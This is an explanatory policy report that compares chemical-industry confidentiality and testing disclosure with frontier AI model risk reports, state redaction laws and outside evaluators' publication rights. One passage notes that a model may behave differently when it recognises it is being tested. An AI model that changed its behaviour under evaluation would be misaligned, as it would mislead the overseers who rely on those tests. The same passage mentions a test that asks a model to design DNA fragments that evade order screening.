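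Anthropic based the decision mainly on the judgement of people who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, reassured users too readily and made errors that only a specialist would catch. Experts rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert, and none gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Of the three chemists, two rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. Several 4s might have changed the outcome, but Anthropic does not say how many it would have taken.

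An outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below the threshold, but it objected to how much depended on a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten. The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability. They estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, based on the cost of the model's tokens and researchers' wages. They were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess some other risks.

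Anthropic did try a larger budget of 24 hours and two million tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But in that version the model also received eight graded reports from another model's earlier attempts, so readers cannot tell how much the extra time and tokens contributed. A run with the larger budget and no earlier reports would have answered the reviewers' objection.

The reviewers could make their point about resources only because Anthropic had published the time limits and the token budget. Similarly, Jennifer Sass could question Eastman's rat study because she knew how many rats it had used at each dose. Disclosing such details exposes a developer to criticism that a vaguer report would have avoided, so developers have less incentive to disclose them.

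### Absent, substituted and waived tests

Model reports have the same kinds of gaps as chemical dossiers (missing tests, substituted tests and weak reasons for leaving a test out), but readers find the gaps in model reports harder to spot.

Without a legal list of tests, readers can't easily tell which evaluations a developer did not run. They could notice if a report skipped one of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice altogether. To notice a missing test for a risk that the report does cover, they have to know the field well enough to think of that test.

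Substituted tests are common, and some are sensible. Anthropic's experts mostly worked with an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that it had trained without the usual refusals, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. But Anthropic placed the model below the threshold because of weaknesses its experts noticed, and it suspects those weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in the earlier version. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence, but it also reports seeing similar weaknesses in the final model. A firm would have to make much the same argument under REACH to use test data from a similar substance. Outsiders can judge whether Anthropic's argument is plausible, but they cannot compare the two versions.

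Anthropic also gives reasons for some of the tests it omits. It no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research ability because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them, so the results would reveal little. That would be a sound reason for a waiver under REACH. Anthropic now relies partly on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of how fast its research is moving. Outsiders could read the results of the old tests, but Anthropic redacted many of the internal measures from the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026).

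### The developers' reasons

Reed and colleagues acknowledge several reasons developers have for leaving things out. An example question about biological weapons might reveal sensitive information, and published questions can end up in a later model's training data. A full description of elicitation could help an attacker get more out of the model, or help a competitor. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with the sensitive parts removed, and showing the full elicitation method to an independent party that can publicly vouch for it.

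These reasons do not explain why developers fail to state in advance what results would alarm them. Doing so is difficult because they weigh many kinds of evidence together, and a fixed rule might force a bad decision. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of such results, which the developer could revise. Anthropic's two marks for the RNA test partly meet this request.

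The testing methods are also new, and some tests turn out to be poor. Anthropic plans to drop one that asks a model to design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. It found that the automatic grading could reject designs that might work and pass some that would not. Even a fully documented test has limits, because a model may behave differently when it recognises the test.

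Reports have also improved in some respects. Reed and colleagues had the overall impression that they had become more detailed over time. In spring 2025, neither the o3 nor the Claude 4 report gave a margin of error for the virology test. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives one and compares the model's score of 58 per cent with the human experts' average of 22 per cent. The STREAM checklist includes both the margin of error and the human comparison.

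### What nobody has counted

No published study appears to have repeated the STREAM comparison on the reports of 2026. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, so the transparency index is also out of date. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic's improvements are typical, or how much the new laws have changed reporting.

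Less is known about reports that go only to regulators. The full versions sent to the AI Office may fill some of the gaps outsiders have found, but neither the AI Office nor California's emergency office has published how many submissions were complete. The German study of REACH was possible because reviewers working for a government agency could examine the dossiers themselves. No one outside the AI Office can yet do the same with the reports it receives.

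Accuracy is harder to measure than completeness, and the surveys so far measure only what companies disclose. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that laws requiring developers to describe their training data provide little means of checking those descriptions, and that outsiders can hardly verify them by questioning the finished model. Safety results are somewhat easier to check, because an outsider can run a similar test on a released model. But the outsider cannot see tests that the developer ran but did not report, or how many versions of a test it tried before choosing one to publish.

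## Confidentiality claims in chemical law

Outsiders can count the gaps in a submission only if they can read it. In the United States, section 14 of TSCA lets firms keep business information they submit to EPA hidden from the public, and until 2016 most firms could do this without giving a reason.

### How a claim worked before 2016

In 2005, a firm sending EPA a premanufacture notice for a new chemical could claim parts of it as confidential by bracketing or underlining the passages and stamping those pages "CONFIDENTIAL". The firm also sent a second copy for the public file with the passages blacked out, a procedure set out in EPA's *TSCA Confidential Business Information*. On many forms, ticking a box was enough to make a claim. EPA then had to protect the information unless the firm dropped its claim, a court or another federal law required its release, or the agency ruled the claim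 invalid.

Rejecting a confidentiality claim took a lot of work. According to *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010), EPA had to ask the firm for its reasons, assess them, and then ask the firm to agree to disclosure. If the firm refused, staff had to persuade the agency's lawyers to issue a denial, send it by certified mail and wait 30 days, during which the firm could go to court.

EPA told GAO in 2005 that it challenged about 14 claims a year and that firms withdrew nearly all of them. EPA did not have the staff to contest more. Firms were filing roughly 1,500 premanufacture notices a year, nearly all with some confidential material. Even if all 14 challenges had concerned new chemicals, EPA would have contested about one notice in a hundred. It concentrated on health studies of chemicals already on sale, so the paint additive's maker was even less likely to be challenged.

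Illinois once obtained confidential material despite the ban on sharing it with states, through a study it ran with the cooperation of EPA and chemical companies. The state's regulators found toxicity data that helped them decide which substances to include in emergency plans. They also found companies that had reported information to EPA but not to the state, although Illinois law required both. EPA officials told GAO that states had since shown little interest in such data, though EPA had not looked into this closely. States may have asked for little partly because EPA did not disclose which data it was withholding.

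### Why firms claimed so much

A firm's decision to claim secrecy can be put in the same way as its decision to test. Let *B* be what secrecy is worth to the firm, *k* the cost of making the claim, *p* the chance that EPA challenges it and *D* what the firm loses if the challenge succeeds. Claiming pays if

*B* > *k* + *pD*.

Before 2016, *k* was a few minutes' work, *p* was around 1 per cent or less, and *D* was close to zero, because a firm that lost a challenge faced no penalty and only had to disclose what it should have disclosed already. Claiming was therefore worthwhile even when *B* was tiny. It also made sense when the firm was unsure, since it could drop a claim at any time but could not take back a disclosure.

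Claims also lasted indefinitely. A formula that was valuable in 1985 might be common knowledge by 2005, but the firm had no duty to tell EPA, and EPA had no way of finding out. Industry representatives told GAO that they did not object in principle to renewing claims after five years or more.

EPA staff had reason to be cautious about releasing information, because an employee who wrongly disclosed a secret could face criminal charges, while nobody faced a penalty for protecting too much. As the number of claims grew, EPA could review a smaller share of them, so firms took less risk in making unjustified ones.

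The best evidence on how firms responded comes from a study that EPA commissioned from the consultancy Hampshire Research Associates in 1992, which Denison summarizes. Until 1982 EPA required firms to give reasons when they claimed secrecy for a new chemical. About 70 per cent of new-chemical notices from 1979 to 1982 kept the chemical's name secret. After EPA dropped the requirement, the share rose to 92 per cent by 1990. The policy change was probably not the only cause, because secrecy claims also became more common in substantial-risk notices, which firms must send when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. The share with claims rose from 15–18 per cent in the mid-1980s to 48 per cent in 1990. Firms seem to have learned from experience that claiming secrecy carried no risk.

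In 1990 EPA challenged every confidentiality claim in a batch of health and safety submissions, and the firms dropped or narrowed all of them. One firm had hidden its own name and the chemical's in a substantial-risk notice because the health effect was "highly unusual" and it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern", which is a public relations reason rather than a trade secret. Some of the other firms may have given way because the information was no longer worth arguing over, so the result doesn't prove that every claim was unjustified from the start.

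Denison contrasts these results with the Toxics Release Inventory, for which factories report how much of certain chemicals they release. In 1988 firms filed more than 70,000 forms and made only 23 trade-secret claims. Firms had to justify each claim, a senior official had to certify it, and a false claim could bring civil or criminal penalties. These rules raised both *k* and *D*. Part of the difference arises because the inventory covers a fixed list of well-known chemicals, while a premanufacture notice describes a product that competitors have never seen. But it is hard to believe that this explains the whole gap between 0.03 per cent and more than half.

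### What the reforms changed

EPA began with the names of chemicals in health studies. TSCA had always barred firms from keeping the studies themselves confidential, except for parts that reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. But a firm could release a study of liver damage in rats and black out the name of the substance that caused it, so readers could not act on the finding. In 2010 EPA announced that it would deny confidentiality claims for these names, with limited exceptions, and began reviewing claims for more than 16,000 chemical names.

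The 2016 act that reformed testing also rewrote section 14. Firms must now justify most confidentiality claims when they make them. They have to show that they have kept the information secret, that no other federal law requires its disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause them substantial competitive harm, and that a rival could not easily work it out by reverse engineering the product. EPA has 90 days to rule on each claim it reviews. This table shows how closely it reviews claims for each kind of information.

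| Information | Must the firm give reasons? | Does EPA routinely review the claim? | Does the claim expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a chemical already on sale | Yes | Every claim | After ten years, unless EPA renews it |
| Other information, such as the firm's own name | Yes | At least a quarter of claims | After ten years, unless EPA renews it |
| Production volume, process, customers, sales, specific uses, make-up of a mixture, name of a chemical not yet on sale | No | No | No |

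The last row would still have covered Eastman's production volume, which the company could keep secret under the new law indefinitely and without explanation. Congress gave state governments, doctors and emergency officials the right to see confidential information under certain conditions. West Virginia's health department could therefore get the figure, but residents could not.

EPA did not put the procedures into a single rule until 2023, when it issued *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023). Firms must file nearly all claims electronically, certify them and supply a generic name for any chemical whose real name they withhold. If a claim is incomplete, the firm has ten business days to correct it. EPA estimated that the rule would cost the public about $273,000 in the first year and $46,000 in each later year, a small sum for a whole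 industry, though it excludes the cost of duties Congress had already created.

Both sides sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the rule in *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Edwards, 2024). EDF had argued that a "health and safety study" means the whole report, so a firm could black out only what the exceptions for processes and mixtures cover. The court held that the term covers only the evaluation of a chemical's effects and the underlying data. A firm may therefore hide its own name, marketing plans and costs, and also the laboratory's name if it owns the laboratory or has close ties to it. EDF objected that such details help readers judge a study's reliability. That seems right for the laboratory's name, since readers would most want to know who ran the test when it was the manufacturer.

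The industry won a narrower point when the court struck down part of the 2023 rule. EPA's public list identifies each chemical with a secret name by a random six-digit number, and an importer may know only that number. The rule required an importer that reported by number to claim and justify secrecy for a name it did not know. If the importer failed to do so, the chemical's maker lost protection for the name.

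### The first claims to expire

The ten-year limit began to take effect in June 2026. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reports that EPA expected claims in several thousand submissions to come up for renewal by the end of 2027. *CBI in the Crosshairs*, a 2026 slide deck by the industry lawyers Berger and Estreicher, lists some of the first chemical names affected. One of them, for a chemical whose notice number dates from 1989, could have stayed secret indefinitely without the limit.

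EPA must warn a firm at least 60 days before a claim expires. The firm then has until 30 days before the claim expires to ask for another ten years and explain why it still needs secrecy. If the firm misses that date, EPA may publish the information without further notice. For chemical names, the ten years start with the first claim that any company made, so a firm that filed later can lose protection before its own ten years are up.

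This reverses the old default, so a firm that does nothing now loses its claim. Steptoe describes an industry worried about missed messages and staff who have left, and some firms will probably lose real secrets because an email went to the wrong person. EPA may also have only 30 days to rule on a renewal, because it must do so before the claim expires. Beveridge & Diamond reports that claims had begun to lapse by mid-2026, but nobody appears to have published how many.

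### What EPA's review figures show

The new law produced the first large set of official decisions on secrecy claims. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases the agency received between 22 June 2016 and 1 April 2025.

| Outcome | Cases | Share of final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| EPA approved every claim it reviewed | 6,483 | 61% |
| EPA denied every claim it reviewed | 3,042 | 28% |
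| EPA approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |
| All final decisions | 10,693 | 100% |

The firm lost at least one claim in 39 per cent of decided cases. Counting another 573 cases, in which firms withdrew all their claims, raises the share to 42 per cent. The sample is more representative than ECHA's compliance checks, which concentrate on suspicious dossiers. EPA reviews every claim to keep the name of a chemical on sale confidential. For other claims, it has said that it picks every fourth submission.

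EPA can deny a confidentiality claim even when the formula behind it is a real secret, if the firm sends its reasons late, leaves out the certificate or forgets the generic name, and does not correct the mistake. Other denials show that the firm claimed something that was not secret. When EPA published its first 667 decisions in December 2019, its standard explanation for a denial was that some of the claimed information was in "a public data source". Information that anyone can look up is not a trade secret, although the firm may not have known that a supplier or patent office had published it.

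The approvals are uncertain too, and the 61 per cent probably includes some claims that a stricter reviewer would have denied. In *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency*, Denison examined those 667 decisions and found that EPA had justified 608 approvals with the same sentence, which gave no reason except that the submission met the legal requirements. In one approved notice, the public copy of an eight-page safety data sheet was a single blank page, even though these sheets mostly describe hazards and precautions, which firms generally may not hide. EPA also never mentioned reverse engineering, although earlier in 2019 a court had ordered the agency to consider it.

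Another 4,006 cases contained only claims that are exempt from review, so EPA did not judge them. EPA's spreadsheet gives a short reason for each final decision, so a researcher could count how many denials concern public information and how many concern paperwork. Until someone does, the figures support only the conclusion that firms could not or did not justify at least one claim in about two cases out of five.

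The denial rate has also risen sharply. In the first 667 decisions, firms lost at least one claim in 9 per cent of cases. EPA's April 2025 table lists 464 more decisions than its October 2024 version, and firms lost at least one claim in 314 of them (68 per cent). EPA may have become stricter, or may have been working through weaker claims. Since August 2021 it has also counted a filing that covers several chemicals as several cases, so one bad explanation can appear as many denials.

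EPA's April 2025 table lists 17,364 cases as still under review, which cannot be right. The total of 25,027 cases, minus 10,693 decisions and 6,814 cases that needed no decision, leaves 7,520. The October 2024 table listed 7,121 cases under review, close to the 7,009 implied by its totals. The 17,364 may be a misplaced count of finished cases, which came to about 17,500.

Even the smaller backlog is large for an agency with a 90-day deadline, and it is growing. EPA received 1,948 new cases in those six months and finished 1,437. The law also required EPA to review the secret names of all chemicals in active use, and the agency twice postponed the deadline, the second time to February 2026. EPA (2025) attributed the second delay to the number of submissions, computer problems and a lack of resources.

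### What EDF found in the public files

About 20 months after the new law passed, EDF checked its effect by asking EPA's document centre for the public files on about 70 new chemicals, most of which EPA had cleared as not likely to present an unreasonable risk. *No justification* (Schwarz and Denison) reports that 60 per cent of the documents contained no meaningful information because firms had blacked out most or all of the text. Only 19 of the 69 files included any reasons for secrecy.

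Firms had blacked out all or part of 55 of the 78 health and safety studies in the files. They had given reasons for only six of the 78, and those reasons appeared in four files. In three of these, the firm wanted to protect the chemical's name, and in the fourth it had blacked out the reason as well.

Schwarz and Denison also examined the safety data sheets in the 19 files with reasons. Firms had blacked out at least part of 17 sheets, and in eight cases they said they owed no explanation because a safety data sheet was "marketing and sales information", a category exempt from review. A firm that stretches an exemption this way avoids defending its claim, which suggests that some of EPA's 4,006 exempt cases deserved a closer look.

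The sample was small, and EDF chose it while campaigning for more disclosure. It also dates from the law's first two years, before EPA had written its procedures into a rule. Some of the partial redactions may have covered only a company's name, which would make them lawful under the reading that the appeals court later adopted, but that reading would not justify blanking out whole studies. The findings also fit Denison's later criticism of EPA's approvals. He counted at least 23 substantial-risk notices in which EPA had allowed firms to hide the chemical's name, and in 13 of those, the firms' own forms showed that the chemical was already on sale.

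### The case for secrecy, and the lawsuits

Firms have secrets worth protecting. *Keeping Secrets Under TSCA Has Never Been Easy* (Bergeson, 2026) describes a premanufacture notice, which may run to hundreds of pages, as essentially the blueprint of a new product. A competitor that read it could skip years of research. A patent would protect the inventor in some cases, but it publishes the invention and eventually expires. Industry says slow reviews push firms to launch new products in other countries, and fear of leaks could do the same.

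This argument supports protecting formulas and processes, but not letting firms claim secrecy without giving a reason. The industry has not consistently defended that practice. According to EDF, the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, told a congressman in 2013 that its members supported "up-front substantiation" of confidentiality claims.

The main dispute now is over who may check EPA's decisions. In 2020 EDF and four other groups sued the agency, alleging that it published notices late, left documents out of the public files and hid health studies. To prove this, they asked to see the redacted text. In December 2025 a federal judge ordered EPA to hand over 84 complete notices by 23 March 2026. The groups and their outside lawyers must keep the contents confidential, and the lawyers must return or destroy the documents within 90 days of the end of the case.

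Bergeson objects that EPA negotiated these terms without the companies whose secrets were at stake, and that the order gives them no adequate remedy for an accidental leak. She also thinks complete notices give the groups far more than they need. The groups can reasonably reply that nobody can tell whether a firm blacked out too much without reading what it blacked out. Her complaint that the companies were left out is stronger, because EPA told them about the order only in January.

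Arkema, a chemical company whose notices were among the 84, sued in March to stop the release. Bloomberg Law's *Court Delays Release of Chemical Information from Arkema, Others* (2026) reports that the court moved the deadline to 22 May so that the parties could try to settle Arkema's concerns. According to The Hill, the environmental groups have also won a ruling from Judge Loren AliKhan that EPA must publish the non-confidential parts of a premanufacture notice within five days. Public comment on a new chemical is of little use if EPA publishes the file after it has decided.

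Inhance, which treats plastic containers with fluorine, brought another case in 2025 to stop EPA from releasing test data on PFAS in those containers. The company had given EPA the data during an enforcement action. Farella Braun + Martel's *Industrial Company Files Action Challenging EPA Disclosure of Confidential Business Information* reports that two advocacy groups had requested the data and that Inhance accuses them of running a campaign against it.

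### Monsanto and the price of a broken promise

Many firms see test data as property, as Eastman did with its rat studies. The US Supreme Court agreed in part in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). US pesticide law requires manufacturers to submit safety data before selling a product, and Monsanto said it had spent more than $23 million on such data. In 1978 Congress let EPA use one company's data to judge a rival's application, and let the public see the health and safety results. Monsanto argued that this took its property, which the Constitution forbids without compensation.

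The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the answer depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

- Before October 1972 the law promised nothing about secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and EPA owed it nothing.
- Between October 1972 and September 1978 the law guaranteed that EPA would protect data a company marked as trade secrets. If EPA disclosed these data or used them for a rival in breach of that promise, the government might have to pay.
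- After the 1978 changes Monsanto knew the terms. By submitting data in return for permission to sell, it accepted them, and there was no taking.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not block the law and could only seek compensation afterwards. The ruling gives lawmakers a good deal of freedom to make disclosure a condition of selling a dangerous product, whether a pesticide or an AI model, provided that they state the condition before firms submit their data. If they promise secrecy and later allow disclosure, the government may have to compensate the firms.

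That freedom has limits. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to give the state their ingredient lists and allowed it to publish them. The judges thought the companies got too little in return. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to extend the *Monsanto* reasoning to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government grants. A law that requires disclosure in exchange for a license to sell a hazardous product is easier to defend in court than one that only requires disclosure.

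### Paying for a rival's data

Pesticide law also separates the right to read a study from the right to profit from it. If a company submits data to register a new active ingredient, nobody else may use those data in an application without its permission for ten years after the registration. A rival may then rely on them if it offers to pay, and an arbitrator sets the price if the two cannot agree. Fifteen years after the company submitted the data, anyone may use them for free.

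If a company submits a study in 2010 for a pesticide that EPA registers in 2012, the company has exclusive use of the study until 2022. From 2022 to 2025, a competitor must pay to rely on the study, and after that can rely on it for free. The competitor avoids repeating the study on more animals, and EPA does not have to decide what the study is worth.

This arrangement weakens the main commercial argument for hiding safety data. Under these rules, Eastman's competitors could not have used its studies for free even if the studies had been public. Payment also reduces *c*, the cost of testing in the earlier formula, because rivals eventually share it. The protection does not apply abroad, where a regulator may accept a published study without requiring payment. American law therefore limits access to certain pesticide data to people who certify that they are not acting for a company that makes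 or sells pesticides abroad.

### What the European Union publishes

REACH also requires ECHA to publish the results of each toxicity study on its website, along with the substance's hazard classification and guidance on safe use, and firms cannot opt out. A firm may ask ECHA to withhold some other items, such as longer study summaries, the degree of purity and the tonnage band, but it has to justify the request and usually pay a fee. ECHA normally keeps exact tonnage, precise uses, the full composition of a mixture and customers' names secret, though it may disclose them in an emergency.

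The fee makes *k* greater than zero, and using tonnage bands is sensible. If REACH had applied in West Virginia, the published tonnage band would probably have shown residents that Eastman's product was widely used without telling a competitor much. But European firms usually send ECHA a summary of each study and keep the full report, so publishing the results would not have let Jennifer Sass check the raw weights of Eastman's rats. ECHA might not have had those weights either.

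Anyone who wants more information can request documents from EU bodies, which may refuse in order to protect commercial interests. But under a 2006 regulation on environmental information, they cannot use this reason to withhold information that relates to "emissions into the environment", except in the case of certain investigations. European courts have spent more than a decade deciding what that phrase covers.

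Greenpeace Netherlands and Pesticide Action Network Europe had asked the Commission for documents on glyphosate, a weedkiller. The Commission argued that "emissions" meant releases from factories. In November 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held instead that emissions include pesticides that farmers release in normal use, and that the public may see data on the longer-term effects of those emissions and information that lets it check whether an official assessment of them is correct. On the same day it applied a similar reading to a request from a Dutch beekeepers' foundation for studies that Bayer had submitted on an insecticide.

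The Court also held that the emissions must be actual or foreseeable, and that a link to emissions in general is not enough. It sent the glyphosate case back to the lower court, which ruled against the two groups in 2018 because the documents they had requested concerned the approval of the active substance, not the use of a particular product. In March 2019, though, the same lower court ordered the European Food Safety Authority to reconsider its refusal to disclose parts of the toxicity and cancer studies on glyphosate. It reasoned that farmers would inevitably release the substance and that the public had an interest in knowing its effects.

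These rulings help most with products that people spread on purpose. They would help less with an industrial chemical that stays inside sealed equipment, because its maker can argue that any release is hypothetical. A leak like the one in Charleston is the hard case, because the chemical was supposed to stay in its tank but reached the river.

Publishing a study in Europe does not give competitors the right to use it, and the cost-sharing rules for joint registration still apply. A firm can use a study summary without permission only once 12 years have passed since the original firm submitted it.

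## Trade-secret redactions in frontier AI disclosure

Congress took 40 years to require chemical firms to justify most of their secrecy claims and EPA to review a share of them. The American states that regulate frontier AI required developers to justify redactions from the start. But none of these states told an official to check the justifications, and two dropped provisions that would have let officials see the redacted material.

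### What the enacted laws allow

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The enacted text, reproduced by AGORA, requires the developer to describe the "character and justification" of a redaction in the published version, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and to keep the full text for five years. The New York and Illinois laws contain a nearly identical clause, and both small and large developers may use it.

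Suppose a developer invents a test of whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. It redacts the description of the test from its framework, explaining that the passage describes a proprietary method that competitors could copy. This would probably satisfy all three laws. They do not define a trade secret, although New York's original bill did, and they do not specify how detailed the explanation must be. The developer does not have to send the unredacted passage to anyone in government and may delete it after five years.

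No official can order the developer to restore the redacted passage. An attorney general could sue, arguing that the redaction was unnecessary and so the framework breaks the law, and a court would decide. But the attorney general sees only the redacted version, like the public, so any suspicion might have to come from inside the company. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report violations.

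Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act had stronger rules. The legislature's original bill required developers to keep the full text for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The version that the governor signed first also required them to show unredacted copies to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, contains neither provision (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026, a client alert from the law firm Wiley). Under the final act, the new state office may consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks, but the act does not specify whether the office could demand full copies.

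Illinois relies on a yearly audit. The auditor may read the unredacted version of everything the developer has published and checks compliance with the section of the act that contains the redaction clause, so the auditor could report that a redaction was unnecessary. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The developer may also redact the audit report, and the state receives only the redacted copy. The Illinois General Assembly exempted any unredacted audit reports that officials come to hold from freedom-of-information requests, but gave officials no right to ask for one. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, says that late amendments, including some on protecting proprietary information, addressed concerns from several parties, among them Anthropic and the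 state's emergency management agency. The audit and the duty to publish a framework both begin in 2028.

In the European Union, the public sees little of what developers give officials. Under the Code of Practice, developers send the AI Office their frameworks and model reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and keep their records for at least ten years. They publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Code does not require them to explain each omission.

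Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive, with exceptions from the EU's directive on trade secrets, such as for a person who reveals wrongdoing in the public interest. Neither the act nor the Code gives the AI Office a procedure for restoring redacted information to a public summary. A journalist could request the full report under the EU's general rules on access to documents, which allow an overriding public interest to outweigh a company's commercial interests. It is uncertain how officials would apply that test to a model report.

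| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a redaction | Short public description | Short public description | Short public description | None required |
| How long the developer keeps the full version | Five years | Five years | Five years; longer for audit reports | At least ten years |
| Who else may see it | Nobody | Nobody, unless the state office asks for frameworks | The auditor | The AI Office |
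| Who can reject a redaction | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues; the auditor can criticise | No set procedure |

### The argument that nobody will check

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, criticised bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. California's became law two weeks later, and New York's and Illinois's are now law too.

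Hattingh begins by noting that almost any information qualifies as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy has commercial value. For an AI developer, that can include its training data, the computing power it used, failed experiments, and even the fact that it is pursuing a certain capability. Some trade secrets also matter for safety, and Hattingh's example is a new, efficient testing method that a rival could reconstruct from its basic premise. The developer could lawfully redact the whole method, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good.

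Developers may also hide information that is not really a trade secret. Often only a court can settle whether information qualifies. If nobody takes the question there, a developer can use an arguable claim to hide something merely embarrassing, as one chemical firm did in a notice about a health risk.

The earlier formula for secrecy claims gives a rough idea of the incentive to make unjustified redactions. The cost of making a claim, *k*, is the time it takes to write a sentence or two. If the attorney general caught one unjustified redaction in a hundred and won California's maximum penalty of $1 million each time, the expected penalty would be $10,000 per unjustified redaction, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

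Hattingh's criticism applies better to the final laws than to the bills. The bills had two weak checks. Every bill except California's let the attorney general ask for the full text, and the Illinois and Michigan bills had an auditor review compliance. New York and Illinois have since removed the attorney general's access. Illinois kept the auditor, but Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge disputed trade secrets. Illinois now requires its auditors to have experience with experts in frontier model safety. That should help them judge whether a redacted passage matters for safety, but not whether it is legally a trade secret.

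### Could a later, stricter law cost the state money?

Hattingh also worries that lenient laws could constrain later ones. Under the *Monsanto* ruling, the US Constitution may require the government to pay for disclosing a trade secret that a company could reasonably expect to keep. If the first AI laws always put trade secrets ahead of public knowledge, a developer could argue years later that it had invested on that understanding. Hattingh cites the 2002 Massachusetts tobacco case, in which the judges found that cigarette makers could expect their ingredients to stay secret because American law had traditionally allowed it, even though no one had promised them secrecy.

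The Supreme Court left the law at issue in *Monsanto* standing, although Hattingh describes the case as striking down part of it. A developer that won on the same basis might therefore get money but could not stop the disclosure. The tobacco companies did stop disclosure, so their case is the more worrying precedent for a state.

A developer in New York would find it harder than one in California to argue that it expected the rules to stay the same. New York's act authorises the state office to consider further publication requirements, while California's clause contains no public-interest exception and no warning that one may be added. Developers also keep the redacted passages themselves, whereas Monsanto had given its data to EPA under a legal guarantee.

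Developers do have such a guarantee for one kind of AI document, the confidential summaries they send state offices of their risk assessments for models they use internally. All three laws exempt these summaries from public-records requests. If a state later published summaries it had already received, the developers would have a claim much like the one the Supreme Court recognised for Monsanto's data from 1972 to 1978. A state that wants to keep the option of publishing should change the terms before it receives many summaries.

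A law can also offer something in return for disclosure, and Hattingh suggests a registration or protection from liability. New York and Illinois already bar large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, and a later law could make publication a condition of filing one. But the tobacco case suggests that permission to do business in a single state might not be enough. Hattingh considers the other constitutional objections easier to meet. For example, a law can avoid most compelled-speech objections by requiring only factual statements relevant to safety.

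### Two proposed remedies

Hattingh's main proposal is a public-interest exception to trade-secret redactions. A developer could not redact as a trade secret any information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks from a model or about how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact it on other grounds, such as public safety. Such limits have precedents in California law, which already excludes some health and safety data from trade-secret protection, and in a federal AI bill, which would let developers who want its liability protection redact only secrets unrelated to safety.

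Under the other proposal, developers would send their redactions, with reasons, to the attorney general, who could challenge the redactions. A challenged developer would get a hearing and a chance to suggest another way of giving the public the same information, and would then publish the corrected document. Chemical law has a similar procedure, and Hattingh notes that it lets members of the public petition for a challenge.

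Hattingh would accept the public-interest exception even without the review, because the exception would shape what companies expect from later laws. The history of chemical regulation suggests the review matters at least as much. TSCA always limited secrecy for health studies, but many firms ignored the limit when nobody checked.

Review would also take much less work for AI than for chemicals. EPA has thousands of cases waiting, while a state office would deal with a handful of large developers, each of which publishes one framework and a few model reports a year. The office would still need staff who understand the subject, and it would have to guard secrets that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. Officials could avoid holding those secrets by reading the redacted passages at the developer's office, as Illinois allows its auditors to do.

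The wording of the exception is harder to get right. "Reasonably informed" is vague, and Hattingh concedes that no one can list in advance which facts will turn out to be critical. If the exception overrode only trade secrets, developers would also have a reason to relabel their redactions as public safety risks, which would keep the text hidden unless an official could read it and disagree.

### What outside evaluators may publish

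The state laws govern what developers publish themselves. When an outside evaluator writes the report, its contract with the developer determines what it may publish. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence".

The negotiations went less smoothly. Reuters' investigation *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals, so the parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A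 third person, who had dealt with the companies, told Reuters that the secrets companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, as Hattingh also points out, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed only secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. According to Reuters' sources, both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's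 talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the developer's consent, and reported that some developers already use those terms.

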